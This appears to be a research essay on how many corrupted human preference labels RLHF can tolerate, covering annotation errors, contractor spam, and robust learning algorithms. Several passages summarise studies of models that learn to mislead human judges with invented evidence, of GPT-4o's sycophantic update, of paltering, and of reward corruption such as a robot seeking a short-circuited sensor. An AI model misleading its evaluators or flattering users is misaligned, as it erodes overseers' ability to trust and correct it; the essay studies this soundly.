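A label that a cleaning method flags may be correct. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, Yeh and Li removed the labels that a majority of six reward models disputed, and the trained model's average score rose from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing those labels instead lowered the score to 3.2. If most of them had simply been the wrong way round, reversing them should have helped. Yeh and Li also read 50 disputed pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many vague or empty prompts, which relabelling cannot fix. They point out that without known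 correct labels, nobody can tell how many bad labels such a method catches or how many good ones it discards.

*RLTHF* (2025) reports the opposite result for flipping labels. It trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped those that disagreed with the model's predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summarisation dataset TL;DR. The language model's win rate against its starting point rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. When Yeh and Li flipped HH-RLHF labels by a similar rule, the average score fell from 6.0 to 5.2. The two experiments measured success differently, so they may not contradict each other directly, but together they give little reason to treat the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that disagreed with the model as errors.

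Counting the labels that the reward model disagrees with also has a more basic problem, because even a perfect model would disagree with the 38% of clean labels in the running example that favour the worse answer.

Using a language model as the judge has problems too. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 re-labelled entries four times to find the ambiguous ones. Jha later tested three other language models on MultiPref. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 points, and they reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped.

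People have re-labelled far fewer pairs. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, drew 160 random pairs from HH-RLHF, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Three members of their laboratory judged each pair and could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". In 25% of cases, the majority preferred the answer that the original annotator had rejected, and in another 25% the majority called both answers bad. With only 160 pairs, sampling error could put the first figure off by about 7 points either way.

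In one of the reversed cases, a user who liked the idea of board games on a date asked for other activities. The original annotator had chosen an answer about board games over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking, which looks like a plain mistake.

However, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of the disagreements among the three re-labellers to mislabelling. They attributed 37% to different thresholds (such as how harmful an answer must be before it counts as harmful), 29% to different criteria, and 28% to questions of taste. This is the clearest evidence that disagreement includes close calls and differing values as well as errors, but it comes from one small sample, and the researchers sorted the disagreements themselves.

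For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), annotators checked 50 preferred answers from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found more than 40% of them factually incorrect. The labels could still be right if the rejected answers were worse. A similar ambiguity arises when a dataset reduces several scores to one label. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that a widely used version of UltraFeedback does this with four scores, so one answer has to be labeled as better even when helpfulness and safety conflict.

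### The figures beside 5,000 labels

The table below applies the main rates to the 100,000 comparisons. The last column shows the reward gap at which clean labels alone would produce the same rate, if every pair had the same gap and nobody could answer "tie".

| What differs | Source | Rate | Labels out of 100,000 | Reward gap with no corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's choices, three days apart | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 32% | 32,000 | 1.4 |
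| Two experts' choices | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 28.6% | 28,600 | 1.6 |
| HH-RLHF labels and a reward model | *RLTHF* | 25% | 25,000 | 1.1 |
| HH-RLHF labels and three researchers' majority | Yeh and colleagues | 25% | 25,000 | 1.4 |
| Summarisation labellers and researchers | *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 23% | 23,000 | 1.9 |
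| Winners named by unanimous experts and crowdworkers | Jha | 9.2% | 9,200 | 1.5 |
| Winners named by trained and public annotators | *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | 4.5% | 4,500 | 3.7 |

All but one of the counts exceed 5,000, most of them by a factor of four or more, but all of them could arise without any corrupted labels. Most of the gaps this would require are unremarkable, since with a gap of 1.5 the better answer wins 82% of the time. The gap in the last row is the exception, because labelers had already marked most of the close calls "equally good". With the running example's gap of 0.5, two clean labels on the same pair would disagree 47% of the time.

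Disagreement rates can also understate corruption, because annotators who make the same mistake don't disagree with each other. Estimating an error rate from an agreement rate therefore requires further assumptions about how the errors arise.

In Jha's data, experts and crowdworkers disagreed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from models that differed widely in quality. If close calls explained all the disagreement, the second figure should be lower than the first. This is weak evidence that other causes may contribute, because a stronger model does not give a clearly better answer to every prompt.

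The published rates are therefore consistent with a corruption rate well under 5% or above 20%, so they do not support setting the budget at 5,000.

### Failures in the supply of labels

Individual annotators mislabel some examples, but sometimes a software fault or a group of contractors spoils many labels at once.

The scoring error in UltraFeedback is the best documented case. Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, found it by sorting the preferred answers by score and reading those at the top. Some had the highest possible score, 10, but a highly negative written critique. A quick search found hundreds of such examples, and the company had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 by the time it described the error. The version of the data used to train Zephyr, an open chat model, had the same mismatch.

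In the running example, an error of that size would use up 40% of the budget. It would also be far more harmful than 2,000 random flips, because it marks answers the judge thought terrible as the best. Agreement statistics might not have revealed it, since a faulty script makes the same mistake every time. Argilla noticed it because the dataset included written critiques to compare with the scores, a check that isn't possible when a dataset records only which answer won.

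The evidence about contractors is less complete. In 2025 the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents belonging to Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators to large AI developers. According to Futurism, the documents concern a programme that was supposed to provide experts to help train Google's AI systems. During 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors submitted large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT models, and many of them were still paid.

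Scale AI disputes the story. In a reply quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a spokesperson said it was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. The reply implies that there was spam to remove. No public count exists of how much got through, or how much of it was preference labels rather than written text. The case shows that a large supplier can have a serious spam problem for months, but it does not provide an error rate that could be used in a guarantee.

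It also shows that contractors have used language models for work that was meant to come from human experts. Wang and colleagues forbade their annotators to use such tools when they collected HelpSteer3-Preference, but we can't tell from a ban how many people break it. If annotators pass pairs to a language model and copy its choices, their labels may share its biases, such as the sensitivity to answer order that Jha measured. Several annotators who use the same model would then make the same errors while appearing to agree independently.

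Even honest suppliers can differ in ways that affect a whole batch of labels. Scale AI supplied the annotators for three of the four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual part. Scale's annotators mostly called one answer better, while Translated's most often rated the two answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, but add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

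Such problems arrive in batches, so a low error rate in the past is weak protection. Suppose 2% of the labels in an earlier dataset from the same 200 annotators were corrupted. A developer might expect about 2,000 corrupted labels this time and consider a budget of 5,000 generous. Then the supplier replaces 20 of the annotators with people who click at random. These 20 produce 10,000 labels, and about half are wrong. The remaining 180 annotators still have a 2% corruption rate and contribute 1,800 more corrupted labels. The total is about 6,800, which exceeds the budget even though the earlier rate was accurate for the original annotators.

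### What developers do not publish

Public datasets often lack the information needed to measure their errors. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used datasets rarely contain two judgements of the same output by the same person. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators in four datasets but could do so in only two, because PRISM assigns each conversation to one participant and the version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

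Much less is known about commercial training data. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to annotate data. Developers of leading models do not usually publish how often annotators agree with each other, how often they repeat their own choices, or which batches were bad. The InstructGPT figure is a rare exception, but it describes a model from 2022.

They also seldom say how many labels they discard, which can be a lot. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 main judgements, or 16%, because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other irregularities. In a dataset of 100,000, that would be about 15,500 labels, three times the assumed budget. The corruption rate after such screening depends on how many bad labels the screen misses, and an outsider who sees only the final dataset can't tell whether that rate is 1% or 10%.

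## Checking whether the errors fit a budget at all

Using a corruption budget means assuming that bad labels are a limited set of exceptions to an otherwise sound process. With C set at 5,000 in the running example, the other 95,000 labels must come from the clean process, and training must not change that. Measuring the error rate is not enough to check this assumption, because whether it holds depends on what causes the errors. If most annotators share a mistake, if errors multiply as the model trains, or if the system drifts towards cases where people are wrong, there may be no budget that is both correct and small enough to be useful.

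### When most people make the same mistake

Methods that tolerate corrupted labels generally rely on clean labels outnumbering them. Suppose 70% of annotators would pick a fluent but wrong answer on some pair. A single label on that pair is wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote of five annotators 84% of the time, and a vote of eleven 92%, so collecting more labels makes the result more likely to be wrong. Counting such a bias as corruption can use up the whole budget, as in the first section's example.

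People who check an AI system's output have a particular reason to make the same errors, since they all see the same answer first. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) begins by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better than either the model or people working alone. The reanalysis weakens the experiment's evidence that people can catch a model's errors by questioning it. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, participants who ended up with the right answer had taken fewer conversational turns (4.5 on average) than those who ended up wrong (5.6), and accuracy was highest among those who asked the model nothing.

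Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody detects an error. It stops being oversight once the model is more likely than the person to be right on nearly every question. The turn counts are only weak evidence that people used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern was absent on QuALITY, a test about long stories, but participants there had no time to read the story and so rarely had knowledge of their own to use.

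Their main experiment is more direct. They asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, revised their probabilities, spent about 20 minutes on online research, and revised them again. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

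Final accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, about what a person would get by accepting every answer. Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct. The participants were lay judges with hard questions and simple aids, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts or stronger methods might do better.

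People who defer to the same model are wrong on the same questions. If 200 annotators accepted every answer in a test like this one, a quarter of their verdicts would be wrong, and a vote among them would not correct any of these errors.

The evidence on length and flattery is thinner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were verbose, assertive or sycophantic (telling people what they wanted to hear). It also describes a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes that then wrote long answers of lower quality. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more than other models and rated them less biased. After using sycophantic models, people held more extreme views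 with more certainty and rated themselves more intelligent.

The experiments on flattery measured trust and attitudes, so they don't provide a share of wrong labels that could go into a guarantee. But they do make it unlikely that the errors are random, because a rater who sincerely finds the flattering answer less biased will prefer it again after careful thought, and so will many other raters.

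### When training changes the error rate

If all labels are collected before training, the number of corrupted labels stays the same during training. But many teams train in rounds and collect each new batch of labels on answers from the latest model. They also rely on human judges to decide whether the final model is good. In both cases, people judge answers that earlier feedback has shaped.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes people's judgements worse. They used two tasks with known correct answers: questions about long passages from QuALITY, and programming problems from the APPS benchmark. They trained small language models on each task with RLHF, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and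 could run the code. Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output.

The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model fitted to human judgements on this kind of task, and another with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which resembled how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

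| Task and reward | False positives before → after | All wrong verdicts before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more outputs after training in all three settings, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. The error rate rose for at least 71% of the judges in each setting, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since people used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. On passages, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

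The cause of the effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model was given only the opening of each story during training. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to determine the answer, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. The reward model was not given the story at all. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so training can only make its answers more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

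They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They tested this in only one of the three settings, the general reward on passages, and did not repeat the study with human judges. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the reasoning step explains part of the difference. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where about 35% of the problem descriptions were cut short.

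The original study's finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. The reanalysis casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such models. Wen and colleagues themselves found that training on true correctness misled people far less. Both results fit the view that the danger is greatest where the source of the reward cannot check the facts, such as annotators who have three minutes for a question about medication doses.

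Even moderate growth in the error rate can push the number of corrupted labels over a budget that an early check supported. Suppose a team collects the 100,000 comparisons in four rounds of 25,000, and 3% of the labels in the first round are corrupted. At that rate, the full dataset would contain 3,000 corrupted labels, well within the budget. But if the rate grows by half each round, close to the growth in wrong verdicts on programs, the rounds contain about 750, 1,125, 1,690 and 2,530 corrupted labels, and the total of nearly 6,100 exceeds the budget.

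Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and point out that training on user feedback has already caused this problem in deployed products. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that reached ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

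The usual checks did not stop the release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

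OpenAI has not published how many ratings favoured sycophantic answers, and several changes contributed, so an error rate can't be calculated from the episode. A budget of corrupted labels still describes it poorly, because most of those users presumably pressed the button they meant to press, and a search for slips or fraud would have found little to remove. User satisfaction can also rise as the fault gets worse. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, an increase of 48% over the baseline. RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked on one of the paper's benchmarks, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

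Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, extend the worry to AI agents that do safety research for people to review. If training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. They make this case by argument, without an experiment, and acknowledge that many errors by current models are relatively easy to catch.

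They also expect the remaining errors to be correlated, because the agents share weights and training data and the reviewers share biases. Correlated errors can exceed a budget even when the average error rate is low. Suppose each of the 100,000 labels has a 3% chance of being corrupted. If the errors are independent, the total will almost certainly lie between 2,800 and 3,200. Suppose instead that 10,000 comparisons contain the same subtle flaw, and there is a 30% chance that all the annotators overlook it and mislabel every one of those pairs. The expected total is still 3,000, but the actual total is either 0 or 10,000, so it has a 30% chance of exceeding the budget of 5,000.

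### When the questions move to where people are wrong

An error rate is an average over some set of questions. Training changes which answers the model gives, and so which errors matter. In the first section's example, bad labels multiplied an answer's odds against a rival by about 148. If they do this for a kind of answer that made up 0.1% of the model's answers before training, and all other rewards are equal, that kind makes up about 13% afterwards. An audit of the original answers would have measured almost the same error rate with or without this mistake.

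The same problem arises in debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters argue for and against a claim until their dispute is reduced to smaller questions that a person can answer. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, imagines a computation that would reach a safe conclusion by asking people a vast number of questions. It would be too long to run in full, so the debate checks only selected parts. The computation would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. For systematic errors, Irving proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ. This assumption closely resembles a corruption rate, and nobody needs to know which questions people get wrong.

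Irving then changes the rules of the debate to match this assumption. One debater, Alice, defends a statement and the other, Bob, attacks it. Bob chooses a set of questions that covers at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever the debate consults a person on a question in that set, Bob may replace their answer with any other. If the assumption is true, one of the sets Bob could choose contains exactly the questions that people get wrong, so he could correct every mistake. Irving states that with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win if and only if an argument exists that is robust to an ε share of errors, meaning that it survives whatever set and replacement answers Bob chooses. He is less sure what happens when the debaters' ability is limited.

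Bob's set would be far too large to write down, so Irving keeps a frozen copy of Bob, named Cliff, and asks it about each question separately. Sampling questions from μ then checks that Cliff does not overrule people too often.

The difficulty is choosing μ, which could be a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, or the distribution that trained debaters produce. These can be very different, and debaters might concentrate on strange questions, almost all of them from the small share of natural questions that people get wrong. Suppose people err on 1% of natural questions. If no question is more than 20 times as common in debates as in the natural distribution, people err on at most 20% of the debated questions. If some questions are 100 times as common, the limit rises to 100% and rules nothing out. Developers can observe the questions their trained debaters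 produce, but, as Irving notes, they must still assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone would set ε, and how an experiment could verify it when many questions have no known right answers. Irving offers two partial solutions. Sometimes a team of experts with more time can produce more accurate answers, which gives some information about ε if μ is known, though he says knowing μ is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He concedes that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the method can tolerate while still making progress, which may be smaller than the rate at which people actually err.

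Wei Dai also argues that even a small ε could be too much to allow for, using an analogy in which the people are replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will ever halt. If the debate is about one program, the oracle's relevant answers cover only a tiny fraction of all programs. Even a small ε could therefore let Bob overrule every one of those answers, and Alice would struggle even when she is right. Irving does not address this analogy in his reply. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argues that a single fraction is too crude, because people make different kinds of errors. Being tired, rushed or faced with questions beyond their ability tends to make people err in fairly random ways, while manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction.

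Irving's rule at least gives the debaters a defined way to handle an ε share of errors. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this kind of method will be enough to judge whether an AI system is safe. Experts still disagree on some parts of a hard question after it is broken up, and existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

### Which assumptions make learning possible

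Some assumption about errors is unavoidable. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this for an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which may differ from the true one. Under their "no free lunch" theorem, if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any agent could have.

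The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. If a state's true reward is r in one world, it is 1 − r in the other, and the corruption differs so that the agent observes the same rewards in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in the two worlds. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so it cannot do well in both. In the paper's example, a household robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water has short-circuited its sensor. Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false.

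Everitt and colleagues show that even a tiny budget can fail to rule out such mirror worlds. They allow at most q corrupt states and assume that high rewards are plentiful and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. With 100 states and q = 2, there are still problems on which an agent that pursues observed reward loses 0.99 per step out of a possible 1, and an agent that reasons about possible corruption does no better. Both agents settle on the state that looks best to them, but one corruption can make the worst state look best while the other hides the state that really is best. More experience doesn't help, because a corrupt state shows the same false reward on every visit.

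Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to optimise less hard, by choosing at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Under the same favourable conditions, the average loss per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))² when q of the n states are corrupt. With two corrupt states out of 100, this bound is 0.26 instead of 0.99. With 5% of the states corrupt it is 0.40, so the method helps but still allows a large loss.

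The other solution is to let the agent observe each state's reward from other states. The agent can find a state's true reward if it can observe that state from one known to be safe, or from more than 2q states of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, the uncorrupted observations form a majority. With human labels, if at most ten annotators are corrupt and all the others always give the right answer, labels from 21 annotators on the same pair are enough.

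This works because the corruption depends on the source of an observation, not its subject, as with a broken sensor or a dishonest annotator. But the error can also come from the subject, as when a fluent wrong answer misleads nearly everyone who reads it, and then adding observers only repeats the error. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that human misjudgements probably call for different assumptions from faulty sensors. Of their two ways to learn the true reward, only using a safe source still works when most people share the mistake.

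### Errors that do fit a budget

Many ordinary errors form a limited set of exceptions. Misclicks affect one label at a time and have little to do with what the model has learned. A fraudulent annotator can spoil only the labels in their own quota. A fault in the labelling interface or a bug in the label-processing software usually affects a known period or part of the data. For example, UltraFeedback had about 2,000 faulty scores. In such cases, someone can often use records to put an upper limit on the number of wrong labels without knowing which ones are wrong.

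Suppose the 200 annotators produce the 100,000 labels over 25 working days, or 4,000 a day, and the team finds the following problems.

| Cause | Basis for the limit | Corrupted labels at most |
|---|---|---|
| Misclicks | 1% of all labels, with a margin for chance | 1,100 |
| Two annotators who never read the answers | 500 labels each | 1,000 |
| Swapped buttons for half a day | All labels from those hours | 2,000 |

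The total is 4,100, so a budget of 5,000 covers these causes with 900 labels to spare. Those 900 would cover very little shared misjudgement, because fewer than 2,800 pairs like those in the first section, where most annotators preferred the fluent wrong answer, would use them up.

The limit also has to be based on the cause of the errors, not just on past experience, because labeling faults tend to come in batches. The guarantee has to cover the kind of error that occurs. Misclicks may be close to random flips, but a fraudster can choose which labels to falsify, so fraud requires a guarantee that holds under strong contamination.

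Fraud fits a budget best when a team hires its annotators and knows how many labels each one produced. On a public voting site, one person may be able to open many accounts and can keep voting for as long as the site collects votes. Nothing then bounds the number of false votes unless the operator limits how many votes each real person can cast.

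## Choosing a learning method when the budget is unknown

If a team can trace its labelling errors to causes with known limits, it can use those limits to set the budget for a robust algorithm. Otherwise, it must either guess a budget or find an adaptive method, which doesn't take the corruption rate as an input but performs about as well as a method that does. Adaptive methods exist for some problems, but theorists have proved that none can exist for others, including several close to ordinary preference learning.

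### Guessing too high or too low

RCDB, the online algorithm described earlier, uses the number of flipped labels, C, to set its weights. Di and colleagues also analyse the case where the user supplies a guess, C̄, instead. If the true number of flips is at most C̄, regret is at most of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. This bound grows with the guess, even if nobody flips a label. If the true number exceeds the guess, the theorem guarantees only regret of order T, which every algorithm achieves.

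The table shows the price of different guesses over 100,000 rounds, leaving out the factor 1/κ.

| Guess | Share of labels | Bound on average loss per round, if the guess is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 316 | 0.3% | 0.006d |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.013d |
| 5,000 | 5% | 0.053d |
| 20,000 | 20% | 0.203d |

Suppose 500 labels are corrupted. A user who knew this would get a bound of 0.008d. A guess of 5,000 would give a bound more than six times as large, and a guess of 316 would give no useful bound.

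If the guess C̄ is too low, RCDB may stop showing the best answer and so collect no labels that could correct its estimate. Its bonus for uncertain pairs is large enough to keep the best answer under consideration if there are at most C̄ flips, but more flips can push the estimate further off than the bonus allows for. With 5,100 flips and a guess of 5,000, ordinary annotator errors would probably do little extra harm, but the theorem does not rule out this failure.

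A guess of √T corrupted labels, or 316 here, makes the two terms of the bound equal. As He and colleagues show for numerical rewards, protecting against that many does not change the order of the regret on clean data.

### Why online learners can't avoid the trade-off

He et al. also prove that an algorithm that performs well on clean data can tolerate only a limited amount of corruption. Suppose an algorithm's expected regret over T rounds is at most R on every problem without corruption. Once the corruption budget C reaches order R/d, a strong adversary can force expected regret of order T on some problem. The best possible R is of order d√T, so no algorithm that is near-optimal on clean data can guarantee sublinear regret once C reaches order √T.

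The proof compares two worlds with d possible answers and no random noise. In the honest world, one answer has a reward of 1/4 and the others have 1/8. Each choice of a worse answer earns 1/8 less reward than the best one, so the algorithm can make at most 8R such choices on average. There are d − 1 worse answers, so the algorithm chooses at least one of them no more than 8R/(d − 1) times on average. With probability at least one half, it chooses that answer fewer than 16R/(d − 1) times.

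In the corrupted world, this neglected answer is the best, with a reward of 3/8, but the adversary lowers the observed reward to 1/8 whenever the algorithm chooses it. The algorithm therefore receives the same feedback as in the honest world and still rarely chooses this answer, so it loses at least 1/8 in almost every round. Each intervention uses 1/4 of a unit of corruption, so the adversary needs only about 4R/(d − 1) units in total.

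If R is exactly d√T and d is large, that comes to about 1,265 units over 100,000 rounds, so the figure of 316 gives only the cut-off's order of magnitude. The theorem concerns numerical rewards, but Di and colleagues apply the same trade-off to comparisons. An adversary who flips labels can disguise a good answer in a similar way, with at most one flip each time the answer appears.

An algorithm can be set to tolerate more corruption, but this increases its regret on clean data. For example, with a guess of T^0.75 corrupted labels, RCDB tolerates 5,623 flips in 100,000 rounds, or 5.6%, but its regret on clean data rises from order d√T to order dT^0.75. The tolerated share shrinks as training continues, to 1.8% at ten million rounds, so it would eventually fall below the error rate of annotators who make mistakes at a constant rate.

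He and colleagues point out that their algorithm, given a guess of R/d, achieves the best possible trade-off up to logarithmic factors. A team that trains online against a strong adversary therefore loses little by guessing the budget. It still has to decide how much performance on clean data to give up, since the theory doesn't determine this.

Several newer algorithms also require the user to choose a limit on the corruption. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* sets its weights from the corruption budget plus a measure of the total delay. The user has to estimate both amounts in advance, but not whether the delays are random or adversarial. Its main experiments calculate the setting from the true totals, including a corruption budget of 25, so they don't test how the algorithm performs when the estimate is wrong. RoDiF and Trim-K, also from 2026,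 take a limit on the corruption as a setting. FA-DPO needs no such limit, but it requires the right model of the flip probabilities.

### When the adversary must commit in advance

The trade-off disappears against a weak adversary, which chooses its corruption before seeing the learner's choice. Wei and colleagues' (2022) COBE framework turns an algorithm that needs to know the budget into one that doesn't. According to He and colleagues, combining COBE with their own algorithm gives regret of order d√T + dC′ when the weak adversary's budget C′ is unknown, the same order as when C′ is known. Di and colleagues note that COBE does not work against a strong adversary.

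The two worlds in He and colleagues' proof show why the difference between strong and weak adversaries matters. A strong adversary uses corruption only in the few rounds when the learner chooses the neglected answer, for a total of about 1,265 units over 100,000 rounds. A weak adversary doesn't know when those rounds will occur, so it has to prepare a reduction of 1/4 in every round, which uses 25,000 units.

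This argument assumes that the adversary cannot predict the learner's choices. For numerical rewards, Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) show in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* that any algorithm that makes no random choices has a worst-case corruption term of order dC′, because the adversary can work out each choice in advance. Their randomised algorithm reduces this to √d·C′, which they prove is the best possible. With d = 16 features and a weak budget of C′ = 5,000, the term falls from 80,000 to 20,000. In each phase, the algorithm draws answers at random from a fixed distribution, then drops those whose estimated reward is too far below the best. It uses the budget to set this cutoff, so it is not adaptive in this form.

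Di and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Agarwal and colleagues that learns from comparisons without knowing the corruption budget. The method chooses from a fixed list of answers, and the adversary must act before the learner picks a pair. Annotators read both answers before they choose, so results for this weaker kind of adversary are of limited use for human judgement.

### Trying every budget on a fixed dataset

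Once the data are collected, a learner can run the same method with many budgets and compare the results. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) turns this idea into a general procedure for estimating an unknown quantity.

The procedure starts with a method that takes a budget β, expressed as a share of the data, and returns an estimate. If the true corruption rate is at most β, the estimate is within a known distance f(β) of the truth. If the true rate is higher, the estimate can be anything. The promised error f(β) grows with β, so a cautious budget gives a less precise answer. The procedure has three steps:

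1. Run the method for every budget on a grid.
2. Call two estimates consistent if the distance between them is at most the sum of their promised errors.
3. Keep the estimate from the smallest budget that is consistent with the estimates from all larger budgets.

Suppose a method estimates the reward gap between two kinds of answer, with a promised error of 2β. It might produce these invented results.

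| Budget | Promised error | Estimated gap | Consistent with all larger budgets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 2.5% | 0.05 | 0.70 | No: 0.18 from the 5% estimate, limit 0.15 |
| 1.25% | 0.025 | 0.74 | No: 0.22 from the 5% estimate, limit 0.125 |

The procedure keeps 0.52. The error of this estimate is at most three times the error bound at the true rate. To see why, let α be the true rate and suppose it is on the grid. Every estimate with a budget of α or more is within its error bound of the truth. The estimate at α is therefore consistent with every estimate at a larger budget, so the procedure keeps either that estimate or one with a smaller budget.

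Let b be the budget the method keeps, where b ≤ α. The estimate at b passed the test against the estimate at α, so the two differ by at most f(b) + f(α). That is at most 2f(α), because f grows with the budget. The estimate at α is within f(α) of the truth, so the estimate at b is within 3f(α) of the truth.

A more elaborate version reduces the factor to 2. It draws a ball around each budget's estimate, with the guaranteed error as the radius, and finds the smallest budget for which some point lies in its ball and in the balls of all larger budgets. Any such point can be the final estimate. Jain and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a factor below 2. However, finding a shared point can be hard in many dimensions, while the simpler version only compares pairs of estimates.

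If the true corruption rate falls between two grid values, the bound uses the higher one. Dividing the budget by 1.1 at each step keeps the increase from rounding up below 10%, and covering budgets from 50% to 0.1% takes 67 training runs. Halving the budget at each step takes only 10 runs but can almost double the rate in the bound. Either grid takes little compute for a small statistical model, but 67 training runs of a large language model would take a lot.

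The budget the procedure keeps is not an estimate of the corruption rate. In the example, if the true rate were 4%, the kept estimate of 0.52 would be within 0.10 of the true gap. If the true rate were 15%, the estimates at 5% and 10% would have no guarantee but could still pass the test. Only the estimate at 20% would then bound the true gap, placing it between 0 and 0.80, so the kept estimate could be off by as much as 0.52. The user gets a good estimate but does not learn how accurate it is, a problem the next section addresses.

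Jain and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to regression, which includes fitting a reward model to preference labels. Their proof uses only distances, so the likely obstacle is computing the error bound, because bounds for reward learning often leave constants unspecified and depend on how well the data cover the relevant answers. Jain and colleagues solve a mild version of this problem for random graphs, where the error bound depends on the probability they want to estimate. They first run the method with the largest possible budget to get a rough estimate of that probability, then use it to calculate the error bounds.

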